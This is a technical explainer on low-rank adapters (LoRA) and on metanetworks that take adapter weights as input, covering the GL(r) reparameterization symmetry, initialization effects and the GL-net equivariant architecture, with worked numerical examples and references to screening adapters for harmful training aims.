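# Learning from low-rank adapter weights: the general linear symmetry and what the weights reveal about a fine-tune

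## What is a low-rank adapter, and how can its weights be input to another network?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for changing the behaviour of a large neural network without altering its original weights. Training produces a small separate file, the adapter, which anyone who has the original network can load on top of it to get the changed behaviour. Hobbyists, companies and researchers share many adapters for language models and image generators. Since 2024, some researchers have also trained other neural networks that take an adapter's weights as input and predict what kind of data it was trained on, how well it performs, or whether its training had a harmful aim.

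### How LoRA stores a fine-tune

A large model is first pretrained on broad data, for example by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as turning plain English questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new task produces a complete new copy of the model. One copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes.

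Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Most of the weights in such a model sit in matrices. A matrix W with n rows and m columns takes in a list x of m numbers and returns the n numbers Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains an addition to it:

W + ΔW = W + UVᵀ

Here U has n rows and r columns, V has m rows and r columns, and the rank r is a small number picked by the person doing the training. U and V are the factors, their product ΔW = UVᵀ is the update, and the model with the frozen weights is the base model. Much of the literature writes B for U and A for Vᵀ. The adapted model still multiplies the input x by W. It also multiplies x by Vᵀ to get r numbers, multiplies those by U to get n numbers, and adds the result to Wx. The adapter's contribution therefore depends on x only through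 those r numbers.

For example, suppose r = 1, U is the column (1, 2) and V is the column (3, 4). The update is then the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). It maps the input (3, 4) to (25, 50) and the input (4, −3) to zero. The update responds only to the part of its input that lies along one direction, (3, 4), and its output always lies along one direction, (1, 2). An update of rank r can respond to at most r independent input directions.

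The two factors have far fewer entries than the full matrix. For example, if n = m = 4096, a size that occurs in language models with 7 billion weights, the full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) mentions r = 8 as a rank that can suffice for fine-tuning such a model. At that rank, the two factors together have (4096 + 4096) × 8 = 65,536 entries, which is 256 times fewer. If the model has 32 layers and the adapter changes two matrices of this size in each, the whole adapter has about 4.2 million numbers, while the same updates multiplied out have roughly 1.07 billion. Another network therefore has a much smaller input if it receives the factors instead of the multiplied-out updates.

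At the start of training, V holds random numbers and U holds zeros, so the update is zero and the model behaves like the base model. Training then adjusts only U and V. Hu and colleagues also multiply the update by a constant, α/r, which avoids retuning other settings when r changes. The formula above still holds if U is multiplied by this constant, but someone who has only the two stored factors cannot tell how large the update is. After training, a user can add the update to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the update restores the base model.

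LoRA can apply to any weight matrix, but people usually adapt only some. The Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has stacked layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has four matrices, named query, key, value and output. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted the query and value matrices and did not adapt the feed-forward part. On WikiSQL, a benchmark for writing database queries, GPT-3 reached 73.7% accuracy with rank 4 on both the query and value matrices. It reached 70.4% with rank 8 on the query matrices only, which trains the same number of weights. The rank-4 setting reduced the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

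Very low ranks were enough on these tasks. With query and value matrices adapted, rank 1 scored 73.4% on WikiSQL and rank 64 scored 73.5%, a difference well within the noise. Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to be enough for every task, such as one in a different language from the one the model had learned in pretraining. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 public adapters for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that they differed both in rank and in which parts of the model they changed.

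### Taking an update apart

The singular value decomposition is the standard way to see what a matrix does, and most methods for reading adapters use it somewhere. It writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each vₖ is a unit vector in the input space, each uₖ is a unit vector in the output space, and each σₖ is a number, zero or greater. The vectors are called singular vectors and the numbers singular values. The vₖ are at right angles to each other, and so are the uₖ. By convention, the piece with the largest singular value comes first. An input along vₖ comes out along uₖ, σₖ times as long. The vectors uₖ and vₖ are not necessarily the columns of the stored factors U and V. The toy case above has only one piece, with input direction (3, 4)/5, output direction (1, 2)/√5, and singular value 5√5, about 11.2.

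An update of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values, so for the 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 8 there are at most eight. These values depend only on the update, not on which factors produced it. The same is true of the singular vectors, except that their signs can vary and there is some choice of vectors when singular values are equal.

Researchers compute summaries of the update, called spectral features, from this decomposition. The simplest is the norm, which measures the update's overall size. It is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and squaring and summing the matrix's entries instead gives the same result. Entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread across the singular values. To compute it, researchers divide each singular value, or its square, by the total and treat the results as probabilities. Entropy is zero when only one singular value is nonzero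 and highest when all are equal. Other features include the leading directions, u₁ and v₁.

Hu and colleagues measured a GPT-3 query matrix with norm 61.95. Its rank-4 update had norm 6.91, and its rank-64 update had norm 3.57. An update's size therefore depends on training settings as well as on the task, which makes it harder to infer the task from the size.

Hu and colleagues trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 from the same base model. The top direction overlapped substantially between the two, with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the other directions did not. Two rank-64 adapters trained from different random starting points also shared some directions, while two random matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues computed these directions from the factor V alone, not the whole update, and suspected that the weaker ones were mostly noise. Still, the overlap is early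 evidence that separate training runs produce weights with at least a few directions in common.

### Why read weights when one could run the model?

The obvious way to find out what an adapter does is to load it and try it. This works for one adapter but is much harder for a whole repository, partly because there are so many to try. Liu and colleagues write that the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models, hosts "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs". A more exact count is hard to find. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models in its spring review but gave no separate figure for adapters. About half of those models have fewer than 200 downloads, so other users' experience is not much of a guide to many of them.

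The descriptions don't help much either. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to find adapters for generating child sexual abuse material, collected the descriptions and file metadata of 63,288 image adapters from one platform. Fewer than a quarter came with detailed information about their training. The uploader also controls the description, so a moderator cannot rely on it when the uploader has something to hide.

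*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 adapters at random from Hub search results for two model families, and only 6 passed its checks for the intended base model. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model and a further 18% had near-zero updates. The result is closer to the rate at which someone who trusted the search results would get the wrong file than to a measure of quality, since a mismatched adapter may work well on the base model it targets.

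Testing an adapter by running it also requires the base model in memory, a set of prompts and a way to score the answers. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) object in *W2T* that this takes a lot of compute at scale and that the result depends on how the tester words the prompts. Reading the weights takes far less compute per adapter. In the published version of their work, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2025) claim that their networks estimate two common scores over 50,000 times faster than standard evaluation. These are the CLIP score, which measures how well a generated image fits its text prompt, and accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science exam questions. However, they fine-tuned more than ten thousand adapters for the work, so the faster evaluation has to save enough compute to make up for that.

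Liu and colleagues tested 958 public adapters on 62 tasks. The best ones beat the base model by more than 5% in relative terms on several tasks, while for some tasks hardly any adapter helped. When the team merged public adapters with a new one trained on the target task, adapters chosen at random did about as well as carefully chosen ones, and so did adapters filled with random numbers. This weakens one popular motive for searching repositories, which is to find adapters that help with a new task. Screening for harmful content seems a better reason to want a weight reader, because the person who described a harmful adapter may be lying.

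### Adapters as data points

A network whose input is the weights of another network is a metanetwork, a term that Lim, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, use for models that analyse or edit other models' weights. Putterman and colleagues set up the problem for adapters as follows. If an adapter changes L matrices of the base model, its weights are L pairs of factors, and the metanetwork is a function

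f(U₁, V₁, …, U_L, V_L) = y

where y may be a single number, a set of yes-or-no answers, or a new set of factors.

Each adapter counts as one data point, even if it holds millions of numbers, and its label is something the experimenter already knows about it. In one task from Putterman and colleagues, each adapter lets an image generator produce one person's face, and the label is an attribute of that person, such as whether he has facial hair. The metanetwork has to predict the attribute from the adapter's weights, without any pictures. In other tasks the label is a test score, which the experimenter has to measure once for each adapter by running it.

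From there on, it is ordinary supervised learning. Han and colleagues, for example, use 80% of their adapters for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. A good test result means that the metanetwork can handle new adapters from the same collection, made by the same people with the same recipe, but it may not handle adapters made by other people.

The idea that weights alone could suffice comes from work on much smaller networks. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, on four image datasets. They randomly varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each dataset, they trained predictors of accuracy on 15,000 of the networks and tested them on the rest. On a greyscale version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, their best predictor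 reached an R² of 0.984, meaning it accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy.

That predictor's input was 56 summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights in each layer. The same method scored slightly lower, 0.970, with all 4,970 raw weights as input. Many of the classifiers were no more accurate than guessing, so part of the task was presumably just to separate failed training runs from successful ones. Even when an elaborate metanetwork does well, a few crude statistics may do as well or better.

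Unterthiner and colleagues also trained only one network for each combination of settings, so that networks with the same settings could not end up in both the predictor's training set and its test set. In an earlier dataset by other researchers, three networks shared each combination and differed only in their random starting point. The quantity to predict, the gap between training and test performance, varied about a hundred times less among networks with the same settings than across the whole collection. If one such network is in the training set and another is in the test set, a predictor can score well by recognising their shared settings. The same can happen with adapters when an experimenter trains several on the same data.

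Later work paid more attention to the structure of the input. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) designed metanetworks around the fact that reordering the neurons within a hidden layer rearranges the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Lim and colleagues extended this to many more kinds of network. Researchers began to study adapters specifically in 2024, and Putterman and colleagues credit two works from that year. Salama and colleagues estimated the size of the fine-tuning dataset from an adapter's singular values, and Dravid and colleagues edited personalised image generators by moving through the space of their adapter weights. *Learning on LoRAs* then addressed the general problem of learning from adapter weights.

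Understanding its approach requires three terms, which are easiest to explain with a point cloud. A point cloud is the list of 3D coordinates that a laser scanner records for an object such as a mug. Turning the mug changes every coordinate in the list.

- A function is invariant if turning the mug leaves its output the same, as with a program that outputs the word "mug".
- A function is equivariant if its output turns along with the mug, as with a program that outputs the direction of the handle.
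- A canonical form is one agreed position, say with the handle pointing north, into which a program turns every scan before any further processing.

Replacing an adapter's matrices (U, V) with (UR, VR⁻ᵀ), for any invertible r by r matrix R, changes the stored numbers but not the update UVᵀ.

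## Why do many different weight files describe the same adapter?

The matrix R cancels when the two new factors are multiplied together. R⁻¹ is the inverse of R, the matrix that undoes it, and R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of that inverse. Transposing a product reverses the order of its parts, so (VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ equals R⁻¹Vᵀ, and

(UR)(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = U R R⁻¹ Vᵀ = UVᵀ

Replacing (U, V) with (UR, VR⁻ᵀ), where R is any invertible r by r matrix, is called a reparameterization. The invertible r by r matrices form the general linear group, GL(r), and the pairs that reparameterization can reach from (U, V) form the orbit of (U, V). Every pair in an orbit adds the same update to the base model, so the adapted models behave identically apart from rounding errors.

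Here is a small case with r = 2 and n = m = 3, where each inner bracket is one row:

U = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]], V = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]], R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The new factors are

UR = [[2, 2], [0, 1], [0, 0]], VR⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1], [0, 0]]

Both pairs multiply to give the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1 and 0. A program that compares the two files directly would probably flatten each one into a vector of twelve numbers and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Here the dot product is 7 and the lengths are √7 and √12, so the similarity is 7/√84, or about 0.76.

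Other choices of R lower the similarity further. Swapping the two columns in both factors brings it to 0. Negating every number in both factors brings it to −1, and averaging that file with the original, number by number, gives a file of zeros, which leaves the model unchanged.

Two flattened files can also have high cosine similarity when they describe different updates. If we multiply U by 100 and divide V by 100, the entries of U dominate the flattened file. Flipping the sign of V alone then reverses the update, but the cosine similarity between the files before and after the flip is almost exactly 1.

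Han and colleagues tested raw comparison on a pool of language adapters trained on four tasks. They ranked the adapters by the cosine similarity of their raw weights and scored how well this put adapters for the same task first, with 100 for a perfect ranking. Raw comparison averaged 35.7, while their own method, which first brings each update into a canonical form, averaged 65.7. A random ranking would score about 25 if the four tasks were equally common in the pool, so raw comparison was poor but probably better than chance. On the maths problems of GSM8K, it scored higher than the canonical method, 33.4 to 25.0.

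### How much freedom is there?

A pair of factors holds (n + m)r numbers, and R can vary in r² independent ways. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 8, 64 of the 65,536 dimensions are redundant, less than 0.1%, so removing the redundancy saves almost no space. The redundancy is still a problem because those few dimensions affect every number in the file, and an orbit is unbounded, since R can be arbitrarily large.

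Each adapted matrix has its own R. Nothing links the factors of one matrix to those of another, so an adapter that changes L matrices has L independent choices, R₁ to R_L. A metanetwork has to give the same output for every combination of them.

Some kinds of R are worth knowing separately:

- If R is a rotation or reflection, R⁻ᵀ equals R. Both factors turn in the same way and neither changes in size.
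- If R is a permutation matrix, it reorders the columns of both factors. This is a special case of the previous kind.
- If R is diagonal, it multiplies each column of U by some nonzero number and divides the matching column of V by the same number.

Every invertible R can be decomposed into a rotation or reflection, then a rescaling, then another rotation or reflection (its singular value decomposition). Rescaling can therefore still change the results of a method that only handles rotations and reflections, as some canonical forms do.

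### Do equal updates always mean the same orbit?

Reparameterization never changes the update. Conversely, Putterman and colleagues prove that two files with the same update always differ by some R if their factors have full rank, meaning that the r columns of each factor are linearly independent.

Suppose that UVᵀ = U′V′ᵀ and that all four factors have full rank. The r by r matrix VᵀV is then invertible. Multiply both sides on the right by V(VᵀV)⁻¹. The left side becomes U, and the right side becomes U′R with

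R = V′ᵀV(VᵀV)⁻¹

So U = U′R. R must be invertible, because otherwise U′R would have rank below r, while U has rank r. Substituting U′R for U in UVᵀ = U′V′ᵀ gives U′RVᵀ = U′V′ᵀ. Multiplying on the left by (U′ᵀU′)⁻¹U′ᵀ gives RVᵀ = V′ᵀ, so V = V′R⁻ᵀ and the two pairs are in the same orbit.

The formula also lets us compute R from two files. For the files in the worked example, with the original as U′ and V′, it gives [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the matrix that produced the second file from the first.

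When the factors have full rank, any quantity that is the same across each orbit is a function of the update ΔW. A metanetwork can therefore work from ΔW instead of the factors without losing any information that reparameterization preserves, although ΔW is far larger.

The result fails when a factor loses rank. Let the columns of U be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and let the first column of V be (1, 0, 0). The update then has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, whatever the second column of V is, because that column is multiplied by zeros. Reparameterization replaces the columns of V with combinations of themselves, so it cannot change the plane they span. If the second column is (0, 1, 0) in one file and (0, 0, 1) in another, the planes differ, so the two files lie in different orbits even though they have the same update.

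Putterman and colleagues point out that pairs of adapters with the same update but in different orbits have measure zero, so choosing weights at random would practically never produce one. However, LoRA training starts with U at zero, so all untrained adapters have the same update, and two with different random V are in different orbits. *Audit Before You Merge* found that some public adapters also have near-zero updates. A metanetwork that is invariant to reparameterization could in principle still give different answers for two adapters that both do nothing, unless its only input is the product.

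### Why the order of neurons is not the problem

Earlier metanetworks dealt with a different symmetry, the reordering of neurons within a hidden layer. Because that order is arbitrary, two networks trained from different random starting points may have similar neurons in different positions.

The r numbers between an adapter's Vᵀ and U are also something like a hidden layer. In an ordinary hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons changes the result, and only reordering or sometimes rescaling them leaves it unchanged. An adapter has no such function between Vᵀ and U, so a suitable change to U can undo any invertible mixing of the r numbers. The symmetry is therefore all of GL(r), not just the permutations.

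Putterman and colleagues distinguish these inner permutations from outer ones, which reorder the rows or columns of the update itself. Outer permutations are generally not a symmetry of adapters. Row 17 of ΔW changes row 17 of W, which computes one output. Moving that row to position 18 would apply the change to a different output, and the base model is frozen, so it can't be reordered to match. Each row and column therefore has the same meaning in every adapter for the same base model.

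The same difference shows up when people merge models. Putterman and colleagues cite earlier work in which neuron order significantly harmed the averaging of networks trained from scratch, whereas simple averaging works well for models fine-tuned from a common base. Consistent with this, an ordinary network in their own experiments predicted image quality quite well from the multiplied-out updates, even though it had no provision for reordered rows or columns. The same kind of network did badly with the raw factors.

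Adapters for different base models do not share this order, so row 17 in one model has no particular relation to row 17 in the other.

### Other kinds of adapter

Putterman and colleagues worked out the symmetry for several LoRA variants. PiSSA starts the factors from the largest singular components of W, so U does not begin at zero, and LoRA+ uses a different training algorithm. Both still store a pair of factors and use their product, so they have the same symmetry as standard LoRA.

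DoRA stores U, V and a list of m lengths. It computes W + UVᵀ and then rescales each column to its listed length. Reparameterization does not change UVᵀ, so it does not change the rescaled matrix either. Changing the lengths generally changes the model, so they are invariants that a metanetwork can take as they are.

Kronecker adapters combine two small matrices by replacing each entry of the first with a copy of the second multiplied by that entry. They lack the large symmetry of ordinary adapters, since the update stays the same only when the first matrix is multiplied by a nonzero number s and the second is divided by s. An ordinary adapter of rank 1 has the same freedom, because an invertible 1 by 1 matrix is a nonzero number. For example, with s = 2, the columns (1, 2) and (3, 4) become (2, 4) and (1.5, 2), which give the same update.

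### The symmetry does not hold during training

Two equivalent files behave the same when a user loads them, but they can drift apart if the user keeps training them. Let G be the gradient with respect to W, a matrix that records how the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes with each entry. The gradients for the factors are GV for U and GᵀU for V. One step of gradient descent with a small learning rate η therefore changes the update by approximately

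−η(GVVᵀ + UUᵀG)

Doubling U and halving V leaves the update the same, but it divides the first term by four and multiplies the second by four, so the next step usually goes in a different direction. Rotations don't have this effect because they leave VVᵀ and UUᵀ unchanged.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a numerical example in which the largest curvature of the loss is 7 at one point and about 19 at an equivalent point. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) proposes an optimizer that makes the same change to the update for every equivalent pair, and shows that most commonly used optimizers do not, even for simple rescaling. So training ends at a point on the orbit that depends on where it began, rather than at a random one.

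### What the random start does to the update

The starting point also affects the update itself, and no reparameterization can remove this effect. At the start, U is zero and V is a random matrix V₀. The gradient for V is GᵀU, which is zero, so V does not move in the first step. U becomes −ηGV₀. After one step of gradient descent, the update is

ΔW = −ηGV₀V₀ᵀ

Full fine-tuning would have changed W by −ηG. If the columns of V₀ are at right angles and have length 1, multiplying G by V₀V₀ᵀ projects each row of G onto the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of V₀. With m = 4096 and r = 8, projecting onto a random space keeps on average 8/4096 of the gradient's squared norm, about 0.2%. Another random start keeps a different 0.2%, so two adapters trained on the same data from different starts can have first updates with a cosine similarity close to zero, even when the comparison uses the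 product of each adapter's factors.

For example, suppose the first step of full fine-tuning would add the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). With r = 1, LoRA adds the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (6, 0) if V₀ = (1, 0), or rows (0, 4) and (0, 8) if V₀ = (0, 1). Both updates have the output direction (1, 2), which comes from the gradient, but their input directions come from V₀ and are perpendicular.

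These two adapters may still come to give the same outputs on every input they receive. If all the inputs are multiples of (3, 4), further training can enlarge U until both adapters map (3, 4) to (25, 50). *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that if the inputs to a layer span at most r dimensions, then for practically any random V there is a U that reproduces a given adapter exactly on those inputs. The updates are different matrices in different orbits, although they disagree only on inputs that never occur, so even a metanetwork that handles GL(r) perfectly will receive them as different inputs.

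The formula above covers a single step of plain gradient descent. After that step, U is no longer zero and V starts to change. Several papers argue that the formula still holds approximately. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier finding from the FLoRA method that LoRA compresses the gradients with a fixed random projection. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) writes the total update from a training run as the sequence of full gradients projected through the starting factor, assuming small steps. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) derives the projection for a frozen V and bounds the error for ordinary LoRA at order η³. These approximations become less accurate with a high learning rate or a long run.

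### Which factor carries the task?

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trained adapters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa large, a language model with 355 million weights, on tasks from the language benchmark GLUE, and compared the spaces spanned by the columns of each factor. Reparameterization does not change these spaces, so it cannot affect the comparison. Across five runs on one task with different random starts, the U factors were similar but the V factors were not. Across runs on four tasks with the same random start, the V factors were similar but the U factors were not.

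This fits the formula. After one step, the columns of U are combinations of the columns of G, which come from the task, while V is still the random matrix. Hu and colleagues found that V factors from different starts share a few directions. Their finding is also consistent with this result, since a few shared directions hardly affect a comparison of the whole space.

Zhu and colleagues also reversed the initialization, starting V at zero and U at random, and the pattern of similarities largely reversed. So after training, the effect of the random initialization remains mostly in the factor that started at random.

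The two factors also differ in how much they need to be trained. Rank-8 adapters averaged 87.4 on seven GLUE tasks when only U was trained and V was frozen at its random values, compared with 87.2 for ordinary LoRA. When only V was trained and U was frozen, the average was 85.1. Zhu and colleagues explain that a frozen V discards part of an often redundant input, whereas a frozen U limits what the adapter can output. They prove a version of this for linear regression, but the gap can be small in larger models. On summarization tasks with BART, another language model, it was less than one point on each score.

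Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, repeated the comparison on the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA2-7B, with a classification task and a summarization task. They found that the similarity between V factors from different tasks nearly vanished when they changed the random seed, which determines the starting values. Earlier researchers had attributed this similarity to shared knowledge. In Ban and Ji's runs, V changed little from its starting values, and most of the change in direction was in U. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they found that the U factors remained fairly similar across the two tasks.

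V does change during training, though. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), one of the papers whose interpretation Ban and Ji dispute, compares V before and after training on a GLUE task and finds clear differences. How far V moves presumably depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so treating it as constant in adapters from unknown sources is risky.

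### When raw factors are comparable after all

Raw U factors can be compared directly if all the adapters share one frozen V of full rank. Then UVᵀ = U′Vᵀ implies U = U′, so the only possible R is the identity. If V's columns are also orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine similarity between two U factors equals the cosine similarity between their updates. A random V with many more rows than columns comes close to meeting this condition.

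Several methods train adapters this way for other reasons. *LoRA-FA* (2023) freezes V to make fine-tuning more efficient. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) freezes it for federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and a server combines the results. It compares three ways of choosing the frozen matrix, which score between 91.5% and 92.2% on one language task, too close to say which is best. *SEQR* (2025) uses a shared V to choose more efficiently among many adapters for each input. Anyone training a whole collection of adapters could do the same and avoid most of the ambiguity.

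If adapters share a random seed but V can change during training, their raw factors are only approximately comparable, and the approximation gets worse the more V changes. Flattened factors are a poor basis for comparing adapters with different or unknown seeds. Comparing the updates or the column spaces of U is safer. Those column spaces were similar for the same task across seeds, at least in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues.

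A shared seed can also mislead an experimenter. If someone trains all the harmful adapters in a dataset with one seed and all the harmless ones with another, a classifier could separate the two groups by recognising V₀, in the raw factors or in the update, and learn nothing about harm. Putterman and colleagues avoided this by varying the random start between adapters in their collections, which also makes the raw factors harder to use. When an ordinary network fails on such factors, it is partly because every file has its own random V₀. Multiplying out the factors does not remove the effect of V₀ on the update.

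## How can the symmetry be built into a network's layers?

A metanetwork gives the same answer for every file in an orbit if each of its layers respects the symmetry. Putterman and colleagues designed such a network, GL-net, in a 2024 preprint and presented a later version at the Learning on Graphs conference in *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025). GL-net uses a common design for inputs with a symmetry, in which equivariant layers are followed by a final invariant stage. Replacing (U, V) with (UR, VR⁻ᵀ) changes the output of each equivariant layer by the same R, and the invariant stage removes R before the network makes a prediction.

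### The linear layer

For each adapted matrix, GL-net has two matrices of trainable weights, Φ with n columns and Ψ with m columns. The layer computes

(U, V) → (ΦU, ΨV)

If Φ has 32 rows, ΦU has 32 rows and still has r columns. Each new row is a weighted sum of the old rows. Reparameterization multiplies U on the right, while Φ multiplies it on the left, so the order of the two operations does not matter:

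Φ(UR) = (ΦU)R and Ψ(VR⁻ᵀ) = (ΨV)R⁻ᵀ

The two equivalent files in the earlier worked example are U = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]] and UR = [[2, 2], [0, 1], [0, 0]], where R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. If Φ is the single row (1, 1, 1), the layer adds the rows and gives (2, 1) for the first file and (2, 3) for the second. Multiplying (2, 1) by R also gives (2, 3).

Φ and Ψ treat all r columns alike, so their sizes do not depend on the rank, and the same trained layer can process adapters of rank 4 and rank 32. A network that takes flattened factors has a fixed input length and cannot do this without an extra step. The sizes of Φ and Ψ do depend on n and m, so a base model of a different width needs different matrices. Adapters for convolutional layers, which are common in image models, have more than two dimensions. Putterman and colleagues flatten every dimension except the one with r entries and then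 use the same layer.

### Why there is no other linear layer

Unlike an ordinary linear layer, this layer cannot mix the columns of a factor, combine U with V, or combine the factors of one adapted matrix with those of another. Putterman and colleagues prove that every linear equivariant map has the form above, so all these restrictions are necessary.

The proof treats each row of U and V as a separate list of r numbers. Reparameterization changes a row x of U into xR and a row y of V into yR⁻ᵀ. By Schur's lemma, a theorem from representation theory, a linear equivariant map from one row to another must be a multiple of the identity if the two rows transform in the same way, and zero if they do not.

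A few simple choices of R are enough to check this. Let T be a linear map from one row to another.

- If both rows belong to the U of one adapted matrix, T(xR) must equal T(x)R for every R. Choosing a diagonal R with r different entries shows that T cannot mix coordinates. Choosing an R that swaps two coordinates shows that T must treat them alike. T therefore multiplies the whole row by one number.
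- If T goes from a row of U to a row of V, choose R = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. This doubles x, so it doubles T(x). But equivariance requires T(x) to halve, because rows of V transform by R⁻ᵀ. Only T = 0 satisfies both.
- If the two rows belong to different adapted matrices, their reparameterizations are independent. Doubling the first row and leaving the second alone would require T(x) to double and stay the same, so again T = 0.

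Each row of the output is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of U, with the entries of Φ as coefficients. The same goes for V and Ψ. The bias, the constant that ordinary layers add, must be zero because no other constant stays the same under every R.

As a result, linear layers keep the adapted matrices separate, and GL-net combines them only in its last stage. A nonlinear layer could combine them earlier, for instance by multiplying a row of U₁ by a number computed from U₂V₂ᵀ. This number is invariant, so the multiplication would preserve the symmetry.

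### Nonlinear layers

Several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one linear layer, so neural networks normally have a nonlinear function between them. The most common is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU doesn't work here because it breaks the symmetry. For example, let r = 1, let U be the column (2, −1), and let R = −1, which flips the signs in both factors. ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). To be equivariant, it would have to turn the flipped column (−2, 1) into (−2, 0), but it turns it into (0, 1).

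Any other function s that acts on each number separately has the same problem, unless it multiplies by a constant. If R = cI, s must satisfy s(ca) = c·s(a) for every nonzero c, and only multiplication by a constant satisfies this.

Putterman and colleagues instead multiply whole rows by invariant numbers:

- new row i of U = σ(sum of row i of UVᵀ) × row i of U
- new row i of V = σ(sum of column i of UVᵀ) × row i of V

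Here σ is any function of one number. The sums come from the update, so they are the same for every file in the orbit, and multiplying a row by a number commutes with R. The team often chose a σ that is 1 for positive sums and 0 otherwise, so the layer keeps rows with positive sums and sets the others to zero. In the example, let V be the column (3, 4). The update then has rows (6, 8) and (−3, −4), with sums 14 and −7. The layer therefore turns U into (2, 0) and the flipped file's U into (−2, 0), as it should. The column sums are 3 and 4, so V does not change.

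The row sums equal U times the sum of the rows of V, so a program can compute them without multiplying out the update. However, the team often left out the nonlinear layer. When they tuned the number of linear layers, one was frequently enough, which leaves no place for a nonlinear layer before the final stage. They suggest the nonlinear layer may matter more when the output is itself an adapter, as in editing or merging, but leave those tasks to future work.

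### From factors to a prediction

The final stage, or head, multiplies the reduced factors together:

(ΦUR)(ΨVR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = (ΦU)(ΨV)ᵀ

R cancels in these products, just as it does in the update itself, so the layers that follow can mix the entries freely without any symmetry constraint. The head lists the entries of the products for all the adapted matrices and passes them to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard network of fully connected layers with nonlinear functions between them.

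Reducing the factors before multiplying them takes far fewer multiplications than computing the full update. For n = m = 4096 and 32 hidden rows, Φ and Ψ have 32 × 4096 = 131,072 weights each, or 262,144 in total. The product of the reduced factors is a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries, while the full update has 16,777,216. At rank 8, computing the smaller matrix takes about 2.1 million multiplications, and computing the full update takes about 134 million.

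The difference is larger for a whole adapter. The table below is for 64 matrices of this size, each adapted at rank 8, and an MLP with 32 units in its first layer.

| Input to the MLP | Numbers in the input | Trainable weights up to and including the MLP's first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 4.2 million | 134 million |
| Multiplied-out updates | 1.07 billion | 34 billion |
| Reduced products (GL-net) | 65,536 | 18.9 million |

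Even 18.9 million weights is a large number to fit to a few thousand adapters, the size of the preprint's collections. Most of the weights are in Φ and Ψ.

### What a single layer measures

With one linear layer, the reduced product is ΦUVᵀΨᵀ, which equals ΦΔWΨᵀ. Let φ be a row of Φ and ψ a row of Ψ, both written as columns. The corresponding entry of the product is

φᵀΔWψ

This number is the update's response to the input ψ, measured along the output direction φ. For each adapted matrix, GL-net learns 32 input directions and 32 output directions, and the MLP receives the responses for all 1,024 pairs.

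The rank-1 update from the first example, with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), maps ψ = (3, 4) to (25, 50). The response along φ = (1, 2) is 25 + 100 = 125. The response along φ = (2, −1) is zero because this direction is perpendicular to every output of the update.

One-layer GL-net is therefore a restricted version of an MLP on the multiplied-out update. In that MLP, each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of all 16.8 million entries, with a separate weight for each. Each first-layer unit in GL-net also computes a weighted sum of these entries, but its weights form a matrix of rank 32 or less, built from the same φ and ψ vectors for every unit. Both networks are fully invariant, so the symmetry can't explain a difference between them. GL-net needs less computation and has fewer weights to fit. In the preprint's experiments, it was somewhat more accurate at predicting properties of image adapters,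 though not on every language-model task.

The restriction discards most of the update. A 4096 by 4096 update of rank 8 can vary in (4096 + 4096) × 8 − 64 = 65,472 independent ways, while a 32 by 32 matrix of rank 8 can vary in only 448. Many different updates therefore give the same reduced product, and training has to find directions that preserve what matters for the task.

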